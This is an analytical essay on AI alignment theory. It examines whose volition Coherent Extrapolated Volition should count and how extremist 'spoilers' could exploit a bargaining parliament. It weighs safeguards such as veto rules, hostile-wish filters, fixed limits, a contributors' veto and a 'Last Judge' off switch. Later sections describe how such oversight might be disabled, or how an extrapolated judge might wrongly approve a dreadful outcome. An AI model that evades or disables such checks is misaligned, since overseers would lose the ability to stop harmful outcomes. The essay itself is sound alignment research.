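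### Counting everyone to avoid a fight

Exclusion also gives people a reason to fight, because anyone who expects to be left out may try to stop the project, seize it, or build another AI first. Yudkowsky wanted an initial dynamic that would give present-day people no motive to do this. If all projects run by would-be rulers or careless people dropped out, he did not know whether the people running the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He thought they could agree not to care as long as none of them knew either.

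Arbital compares this to a scientific dispute. Millikan believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes that it is a million times lighter. Neither wants an AI to assume the other's figure, and a compromise would please nobody. But they could agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence, and they would find it easier to agree before the AI had given its answer.

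If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition, she has to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that it is closer to theirs than Bob's is. None of them yet knows what anyone's extrapolated volition contains. Arbital suggests that they might as well agree to include everybody.

The comparison is imperfect, as the page partly acknowledges. Millikan and Nannikan are both asking about the same electron, but Alice and Bob may be asking about different values. If Alice has good reason to think Bob's volition would be terrible for her, an agreement to count both volitions is a bargain between opponents, and its terms depend on what each could do without an agreement.

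A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that equal weight for living people is the only natural bargain. One person might want to count every creature the AI could plausibly extrapolate, and a rich person might want weight to follow present influence. An old-fashioned person might include everybody who ever lived, and a parent of many children might count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thinks none of these options stands out enough to settle the argument.

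The commenter adds that the obvious way to avoid a fight is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weighting takes a great deal of influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and these people could obstruct the project. A new dictator of the world who wanted to be fair would have a similar problem, because some people would object to dividing all resources equally and others would object to leaving things as they were.

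How much this matters depends on how destructive a fight would be. Suppose that one of five people has 60% of the influence today and the other four have 10% each. If they fight, half of everything is destroyed, and they can expect to divide the rest in these proportions. The powerful person would expect 30% of the original total, so an equal share of 20% would not be enough to prevent a fight. Giving that person 30% and each of the others 17.5% would be enough. But if the fight destroyed 90%, the powerful person could expect only 6%, and everyone would do better with 20%. In this example, equal shares prevent a fight as long as it would destroy more than two thirds of what is at stake.

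People who expect a race for superintelligence to end in disaster can therefore argue for equal weighting even when addressing the powerful. Equal weighting would be harder to defend if one side could win with few losses. The commenter considers the reply that superintelligence will create so much wealth that nobody will need to quarrel. That wealth may satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but it is less likely to satisfy those who care about what the whole world is like, because they, like A and B, may want the same resources for incompatible ends.

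*CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, doubts that any such agreement would happen. It predicts that power politics, economics and Darwinian selection will decide what becomes of the world, and that moral philosophers will have at most some influence through these channels. If so, a few governments and companies may choose the weights without asking who deserves to count. An equal share for everyone would still be a useful demand, because weaker groups could unite behind it more easily than behind a list of exceptions.

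### People who cannot fight

If people are included to prevent fighting, there is no obvious reason to include those who cannot fight. Arbital still includes young children, uncontacted tribes, and any frozen patients whom future doctors could revive, because ignoring them seems unkind, they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offence. A simple rule that includes all living people also avoids arguments about individual cases.

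The dead are outside that boundary. Arbital mentions the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician I. J. Good as contributors to humanity whom the living might want to include. The AI can add Szilard later if most extrapolated people think that is fair. If they don't, he won't be alive to object.

The page gives similar reasons for leaving out other mammals. People might be wrong to think that animals matter morally, and the error would be hard to correct if the builders had given animals votes. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things, such as to rule as emperors over other suffering animals. If animals do matter, extrapolated humans should realise it and protect them. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay likewise leaves the majority to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens.

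Arbital concedes that these two reasons would also justify extrapolating only the people who contributed to the project. The contributors might also be wrong to think that everyone should count, and other people's volitions might contain something horrible. The page therefore relies mainly on a third reason, which is that animals do not sponsor the project and cannot withdraw support, while some people who can withdraw theirs do not want animals to have votes. Arbital considers it reasonable that someone who cares about animals may have to use part of their own influence to protect them.

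Those who want to include all sentient beings, meaning all that can have good or bad experiences, reply that excluding beings because they cannot withdraw their support makes power decide who counts. Children and uncontacted tribes cannot withdraw their support either, and Arbital includes them anyway. Suppose the builders extrapolated only men's values, or only those of the head of their company. On reflection, the men might care a great deal about women, but few people would accept the risk that they might not. Animals face the same risk, and factory farming suggests that people care less about animals than about other humans.

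The danger may be greater for digital minds. Someone could easily copy them in enormous numbers, and it might be hard to tell whether they were suffering. If extrapolated humans did not care enough about them, the harm could be far greater than any that has occurred on Earth.

Counting future minds raises a technical problem. If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create a trillion simple minds that wanted something easy to provide. They would outnumber eight billion people by 125 to 1. A better version would count only beings that exist when the AI makes a decision, and add new ones as soon as they exist. The existing beings could then refuse to let the AI create the simple minds.

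The objection about strange preferences remains, since predators might want to keep hunting after extrapolation, though their prey would have votes too. It is also unclear what an extrapolated squirrel would be, or why a vastly more intelligent squirrel should represent the present one, as Carlsmith's example of the dog shows. But the builders could protect the squirrel from suffering without giving it an equal vote on the future of the galaxy.

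People who favour including all sentient beings acknowledge practical risks. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and misjudge how much they suffered. Trying to include animals could provoke such strong opposition that the animals ended up worse off than under a CEV of humans alone. These risks are reasons for caution in carrying out the proposal, but they don't show that animals matter less than people.

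A wider base could also help with the case in which 80% of people permit torture. Suppose that, in a group of 100, 80 people each want freedom from interference with a strength of 0.3, and the other 20 each object to torture with a strength of 1. The 80 prevail by 24 to 20. If someone creates 100 minds to torture, and each objects with a strength of 1, the total against torture rises to 120. The victims would outvote the people who ignored them without anyone having to be excluded.

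The objections of new minds would count only once those minds existed, so their suffering could begin before the AI stopped it. To gain votes, people could also create minds that shared their opinions. An AI that counted every new mind would need a rule about who may create them, and those who already had votes would have to agree on it.

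## Rules and checks that could limit harm without excluding anyone

If everyone's volition counts, the way the AI combines volitions has to protect people from one another. Arbital suggests a parliament for cases where people disagree. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. Bostrom sketched this kind of parliament in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is right, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord described it in detail in 2021.

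The delegates must act as if a proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the AI will actually carry out the proposal with the most votes. This rule gives small groups something to bargain with. Without it, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. But Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that the rule also gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

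### How one per cent could claim everything

A spoiler is a person whose extrapolated volition sincerely prefers what is worst for others (Yudkowsky's word is "spoilant"). Someone who threatens harm only to get a better deal is not a spoiler. Suppose 1% of people are spoilers who want to create hell for everyone but themselves. The other 99% agree about what heaven would be like, and they value heaven at 1, an empty world at 0 and hell at −100.

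Without a deal, each delegate expects the lottery to make a randomly chosen person dictator. The 99% therefore expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

An empty world is slightly better than that. Their delegates would let the spoilers have the entire future in return for giving up hell.

More generally, suppose the spoilers are a share s of the population and hell is H times as bad as heaven is good. Everyone else prefers an empty world to no deal when (1 − s) − sH < 0, which means s > 1/(1 + H).

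| How many times worse hell is (H) | Share of spoilers needed | Number of people out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion |
| 10 | 9.1% | 727 million |
| 100 | 0.99% | 79 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

Smaller groups of spoilers would also do well. To get a deal, everyone else would give up at most s(1 + H) of the value of heaven. If 0.1% of people are spoilers and H is 100, that is about 10%, or 101 times the spoilers' share of the population. If the spoilers' share exceeds the threshold, the others would accept something worse than nothing. With 2% spoilers, they expect −1.02 without a deal, so they would agree to a world as bad as heaven is good.

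In Cederborg's example, a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They offer to accept a lesser punishment, and the heretics' delegates vote for it to avoid what they must treat as a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

But the spoilers have to be willing to bargain. A spoiler who values hell for everyone else at 100, having the universe to himself at 60 and other people's heaven at 0 expects only 0.01 × 100 = 1 without a deal, so he will accept the universe as a deal. Gregg never negotiates with heretics, so his delegate would vote for the worst punishment and lose, because the AI follows the largest bloc, and Gregg would get nothing from this parliament.

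In *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* (2023), Cederborg adds a second, slightly larger group of fanatics, who have one holy law that forbids negotiating with heretics and another that requires them to do whatever it takes to raise their children in the right religion. If extrapolation makes them unwilling to negotiate, they don't affect the outcome. If it makes them willing, they take charge of the universe in place of the first group. Everyone's future could therefore depend on one detail of how the AI resolves a conflict within a few people's minds.

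Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He agreed that it was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a problem, perhaps including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build CEV.

One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* is less worried, thinking that true fanatics are rare and so their votes would count for little, and guessing that nobody's extrapolated volition would favour eternal torture. But rarity gives little protection in this parliament, as the table shows. The commenter's better argument is that, although evolution may have made the worst suffering much more intense than the greatest happiness, an AI could design minds for which the two are about equal. H would then be close to 1 for those minds,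 and spoilers would need half the votes. However, the people bargaining at the start would still have evolved minds.

Another reader suggests a smaller example with five people, cake and spanking. If one of the five is a sadist, s (the share of sadists) is 20%, and the other four would give up all the cake if being spanked were more than four times as bad as cake is good.

The builders could make the AI do nothing by default until everyone agreed, so nobody would have to make concessions to the spoilers to avoid hell. But Gregg would block any AI that failed to punish heretics, and the heretics would block any AI that punished them, so the AI might never do anything. Majority rule would avoid the deadlock and stop the spoilers, but it would leave everyone else at the mercy of the majority. A good safeguard also has to work against a selfish majority, such as the 90% in Arbital's example who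 would enjoy ruling over artificial people. Arbital assumes they would enjoy it enough to get their way even in the parliament.

### Letting objections count for more

Yudkowsky's rule that "no" should be easier than "yes" deals well with the threat of hell. The AI would need strong agreement to create hell, and 99% of people would object. No lottery could give a spoiler the power to create it alone, so spoilers would have no such power to trade for concessions.

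Spoilers could still object to other people's plans. Suppose everyone cares equally strongly and each objection counts k times as much as a vote in favour. For 1% of people to stop the other 99% from persecuting them, k has to be more than 99. With the same k, a 1% minority of spoilers could stop the AI from curing diseases. Counting the strength of people's wishes helps only if victims fear persecution more than spoilers hate seeing others healthy.

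Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than a wide one. The spoilers could therefore block one plan more easily than they could block every good future. But if they objected to each plan in turn, the AI would need some way to recognise that they were objecting to all of them.

The rule protects against a selfish majority only if creating artificial people requires the AI's permission. The programmers would settle this when they decided what counts as leaving things alone, and they would also choose k. Nobody loses a vote, but the rule favours people who are content with the world as it is. A slave who asks the AI for freedom needs a "yes", while the owner needs only a "no", unless the programmers count continued slavery as something the AI is doing. The protection also might not last, because Yudkowsky later removed these rules from the initial dynamic.

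### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any wish about a person unless the wish shows concern for that person's wellbeing or that person would approve of the AI counting it. Everyone would have the same protection.

The rule works well on the spoilers, because Steve would not approve of counting a wish to put him in hell. The worst a spoiler could then do as dictator is take everything for himself, which leaves the others with 0. Their expected value without a deal becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. They would give up at most 1%, which matches the spoilers' share of the population.

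The rule helps less against the selfish majority, whose wish concerns artificial people who don't exist yet and have no volitions for the AI to consult. The builders could extend the rule to anyone the AI's decision would bring into existence, but then they would have to work out what a possible person would approve of.

They would also have to say when a wish is "about" Steve. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI hurts each heretic by creating and tormenting minds that the heretic cares about. A wish to do this in order to hurt Steve is about Steve. But someone might want the same minds to suffer for another reason, without thinking of Steve at all, and Steve would be just as horrified.

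The exception for wellbeing is also risky. A missionary who wants to save Steve's soul by force is sincerely concerned for Steve's wellbeing, so the AI could count the missionary's wish without Steve's approval. If the builders removed the exception, Steve could also stop the AI from counting his sister's wish for somebody to help him quit heroin. Asking the extrapolated Steve might resolve his sister's case, since he may want the help, but the present Steve would then have to trust a self who might also agree with the missionary.

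Cederborg argues that a person, Steve, has no particular reason to expect an AI to help him rather than hurt him if billions of people decide which wishes about him it adopts. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he argues that this problem affects any AI built to do what a group wants. He therefore thinks an AI that gave each person influence over which wishes about them it adopts would no longer be a version of CEV. He calls this influence necessary for a safe proposal but far from sufficient, even in a world without fanatics.

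He goes too far in arguing that Steve has no reason for hope. Most people seem to wish strangers mildly well, and under some rules for combining people's wishes, that goodwill would protect Steve. But it would do so only if the rule worked as its designers expected, and the parliament went wrong in a way that nobody corrected for years. Having his own say would protect Steve even if the designers had misjudged other people.

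The designers would set this rule by deciding what "about" and "wellbeing" mean. The rule excludes certain wishes but keeps every person in the extrapolation base. A spoiler would reasonably complain that it ignores the wish he cares about most, and Cederborg admits that he has no reason to accept it.

### Striking out hostile wishes

The economist John Harsanyi made a more direct proposal in a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour. He was a utilitarian who based morality on satisfying people's preferences, but he wanted to leave out antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarians owe consideration to others because of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't require them to help that person hurt someone else. "Laundering Preferences", a 1986 essay by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, discusses removing some preferences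 before they affect a collective decision.

Whether a wish counts depends on its motive under Harsanyi's proposal, and on who would be affected and whether they would consent under Cederborg's. If Steve joins a boxing club and his opponent badly wants to hurt him, the opponent's wish can count under Cederborg's rule because Steve agreed to the fight, but a filter for malice might exclude it.

Such a filter would remove the threat of hell if it recognised every spoiler's wish as malicious. A sadist's wish is easy to recognise, but a fanatic may sincerely say that he hates nobody and that justice requires heretics to suffer. If the AI counts every wish for punishment as malice, it will also remove a victim's wish to see her attacker in prison. Envy is also hard to judge, since a poor man who resents his landlord may have a fair complaint.

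The filter does little against people who are merely indifferent. In the case where 80% of people permit torture on private computers, most of them just want to be left alone. The AI would discard the sadists' votes for the permission, but the other votes would still pass it, and the filter would not stop the sadists from using it. The filter would work better against the 90% who want to rule over artificial people, if the AI treats the enjoyment of domination as antisocial.

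Programmers who wrote the filter would have to guess which emotions are good or bad. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to draw on people's own ability to judge this instead. He also strongly disliked the idea that people's extrapolated volitions might decide to give kinder and wiser people more weight, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Harsanyi's answer was that an ill-willed person remains a member of the moral community, though not with his whole personality.

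The value of being included depends on what happens to the influence of the hostile wish that was removed. Suppose 90% of what Gregg cares about is the punishment of heretics. If the AI deletes that part, he keeps a tenth of a vote. If it also gives his remaining wishes the full weight of one person, he has as much say as anyone about parks, music and medicine. Only the first version comes close to excluding him, though he may not see much difference because both discard what he cares about most.

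### A separate world for each group

The AI could keep people apart instead of filtering their wishes. Each person or community would control its own part of the universe and have no power over anyone else's. The spoilers could then rule only themselves and whatever they created.

That last part is a problem because the spoilers could use their share, say 1% of the universe, to make minds that suffer. If each unit of resources can produce 100 times as much bad as good, someone who cares equally about all minds would value the whole universe at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is the same total as in the lottery, but now the hell is certain to exist. People who care only about their own part would be safe and content, but everyone else might again offer the spoilers most of the universe to stop.

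The selfish majority would be happy with private domains, since they voted for them. To protect artificial people, all domains would need a common rule about whom owners may create and how owners may treat the people they create.

The same problem arises with children, even without any malice. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old baby's mind specifies that it should grow into an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's volition might turn it into a kind of super-infant, because the expectation of growing up comes from its genes and its parents. He thought most people would object, but their objections would have no effect in a system that treated individuals separately.

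Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's readers, wanted people to have inalienable rights over themselves rather than power over others. Yudkowsky replied that this would build an individual system permanently into the structure. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent, but he later doubted this view because removing all such effects would also remove much of human nature.

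With separate domains, somebody has to draw the first borders, decide which domain a child belongs to, and decide whether members can leave. Everyone has influence somewhere but is excluded from having it almost everywhere else, which matters most to people who want to rescue someone in another domain.

### Limits that no wish can override

The builders could ban certain outcomes no matter what anyone wants. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend limits of this kind for AI systems in general. They want an AI to have competence as its objective, and to pursue it within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these commitments a floor, above which an AI can adapt to different cultures and to disagreements such as whether to favor growth or conservation.

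Kazeev and Phan argue that widely held preferences can be harmful. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Extrapolation might change many of those adults' minds. But Kazeev and Phan object that CEV still defines the right answer by what people would want, so the AI has to solve the whole problem of extrapolation first.

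The distinction between a constraint and a strong preference is useful for CEV. Kazeev and Phan would not let an AI lie even to improve someone's health, because honesty is a constraint that the AI does not weigh against benefits. Likewise, if torture were outside the set of permitted outcomes, 90% of humanity could not obtain it, however strongly they wanted it. A spoiler could not threaten it either, because even a dictator could not order it.

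But Kazeev and Phan's limits would not be enough. An AI could run a hell competently while being accurate and honest about it. The selfish majority could legalize the ownership of artificial people, and that law could meet Kazeev and Phan's definition of the rule of law, which depends mainly on whether rules are predictable and apply to everyone in the same way. They do not think every law is just, and they say AI should keep other safety limits on lawful but harmful acts. But the builders would need a direct ban on cruelty or slavery to stop these two groups.

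A ban on cruelty is harder to defend in the way that they defend their floor. They answer the charge that the floor is a Western, post-Enlightenment invention by saying that each part of it has an external benchmark. Facts can show whether a statement is accurate, and results can show whether advice was competent. Values such as gender roles, they say, have no such benchmark. A measurement can show that a mind is in pain, but not that nobody may cause the pain, so the ban would need some other justification.

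Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This makes sense for today's AI systems, which developers can retrain, but it is harder to apply to a superintelligence whose first rules may last. If people can change a limit, a selfish majority can remove it, and if they can't, a mistake in it may be permanent. Yudkowsky, who left a bill of rights out of the initial dynamic, thought humanity's volition might add one later and even make it binding on every system that followed.

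A fixed limit lets everyone keep their vote but decides one question before anyone votes, which feels like exclusion to a person who cares about little else. This complaint is weaker when the builders ban fewer things, and a ban on hell would leave people free to disagree about almost everything.

### The contributors' check

Arbital describes a check for the case in which 90% of people turn out to be selfish. The check includes everyone at first and leaves out parts of people only if the result is intolerable to those who contributed to the project.

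1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition as if nobody were going to check it. If any extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes that worry, so that people can't shape the result to get past it.
2. The AI separately extrapolates the contributors, weighted by what they contributed. They can only accept or reject everyone's CEV, and cannot edit it.
3. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
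4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates all existing humans again. This time it discards any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate other people or care about their welfare.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback in the same way. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
6. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely, and people either think again or follow another plan they have agreed on.

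The AI also has to remove strategic reasons from the contributors' vote. Suppose they value everyone's CEV at 4 and expect the fallback to be worth 7. A strategic voter would reject everyone's CEV to get the fallback. Under Arbital's proposal, they should reject only a result that is too horrible to allow, so they should accept the 4. With two votes they can bring about three results, which gives them at most as much influence as the three attempts Yudkowsky allowed the programmers in 2004.

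The weight each contributor gets also matters. Arbital suggests combining how much they did, how much they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. By the last measure, a cleaner who gave a month's wages might count for more than a billionaire who gave an hour's income.

If spoilers had claimed the whole future, the contributors would presumably reject the result, and the fallback would drop the hostile parts of the spoilers' volitions. The test has to be whether someone with unchecked power would respect other people's volitions, not just extrapolate them, since a sadist might extrapolate his victims' volitions in great detail to find out what would hurt them most. A missionary is another doubtful case, because he cares about people's welfare but would overrule their volitions.

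The selfish majority is harder to deal with, although the check described on Arbital is meant for it. The 90% might treat other humans fairly and still enjoy owning artificial people. If "others" means existing humans, the 90% pass the test, and the fallback will be as bad as the first result. The contributors would reject it and the AI would shut down, which prevents that outcome but gives nobody a good future. If "others" includes artificial people, the AI drops the part of each person that would enslave artificial people, but the builders have then decided that artificial people matter.

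Arbital defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the AI include the part of her that would ignore everyone else if it had power. If she thinks it is all right to act without regard for others, she can't object when the contributors act without regard for her. This is a good reply to Alice, but it doesn't answer a kinder neighbour who would never ignore anyone and who believes that Alice's whole volition should count anyway.

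The fallback therefore partly excludes people, although it comes after everyone has had a chance and removes parts of people instead of whole people. The vote is more obviously unequal, because the contributors can stop a future that they find horrible and people who could not afford to contribute cannot. If everyone's CEV were terrible only for a poor minority, that minority would depend on the contributors to vote against it. Arbital answers that people who build something may refuse to let others use it against them.

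### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would have even less control than the contributors. The programmers would appoint someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the extrapolated outcome before it takes effect. Yudkowsky's principle was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," so the judge could answer only yes or no.

Arbital warns that even one look at the result is risky. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV, they might have looked at the result, found no glorious deaths in battle, and rejected a good future. But if they had refused to look, a mistake in their program might have turned the world into paperclips. A judge who could describe the result would also tempt the programmers to adjust it. Arbital therefore imagines a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody else learns anything beyond that answer. Something in the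 simulated future might also damage or manipulate the mind of anyone who sees it.

A judge would probably recognise a hell, or a universe that belonged entirely to spoilers. The selfish majority might be harder to spot, because the torture could take place on a few private computers in a world that otherwise looked happy. The judge would also face hard moral cases. Yudkowsky imagines one who sees parents grieving for their super-infants, reads the philosophical arguments that justify it, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI.

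The judge offers less protection if the builders can keep trying. Suppose half of all attempts at CEV would be terrible, and the judge stops 90% of the terrible ones and accepts 80% of the good ones. After one attempt, there is a 5% chance that a terrible CEV runs, a 40% chance that a good one does, and a 55% chance that the judge says no. If the builders keep trying until the judge says yes, the chance of a terrible result rises to 5/45, or about 11%. Arbital similarly argues that if CEV were redesigned a dozen times, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

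Cederborg objects to relying on a judge, though not to having one. The off switch may fail because of a programming mistake. Reckless people may remove it because they are sure their AI has the right goal. Sensible people may disable it after it has stopped several launches, if they think it is faulty and fear a rival will launch something worse. In each case, the builders might have been more careful about the AI's goal without a judge.

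He also considers a version in which the judge is an extrapolated person. Steve's colleagues try to extrapolate him, but they misunderstand what a human mind is, so the result is not quite Steve. The new mind knows this. Because it did not come from a human being, it feels that it has no right to interfere with a human decision, so it approves a dreadful outcome. The real Steve doesn't object because he doesn't understand the problem. The AI has no reason to object either, since it is doing what its definitions require.

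Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it would not solve this. Cederborg imagines a mind called Dave who approves of any procedure that results in Dave. The requirement would favour minds like Dave's and reject a judge who had noticed a flaw in the procedure. If the AI's main goal depended on a procedure with the same flaw, the builders would have removed the judge who could have warned them about it.

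Yudkowsky's judge seems to be a living person, so this objection does not apply to his version. It does apply to the contributors' check, because the AI extrapolates the contributors before they vote. A living judge has the opposite weakness, since they still share our present sense of horror but may not understand what they are looking at.

Cederborg compares the judge to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes every crash harmless. Stopping a malfunctioning AI could also lead to a worse outcome. Cederborg's example is Bill, one of the billions of people who did not choose the judge. If the judge stops every malfunctioning AI, the builders might be more likely to eventually launch one that works exactly as they designed it. If that design gives Bill no say over what others want done to him, he may have more to fear from its success than from another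 failed launch.
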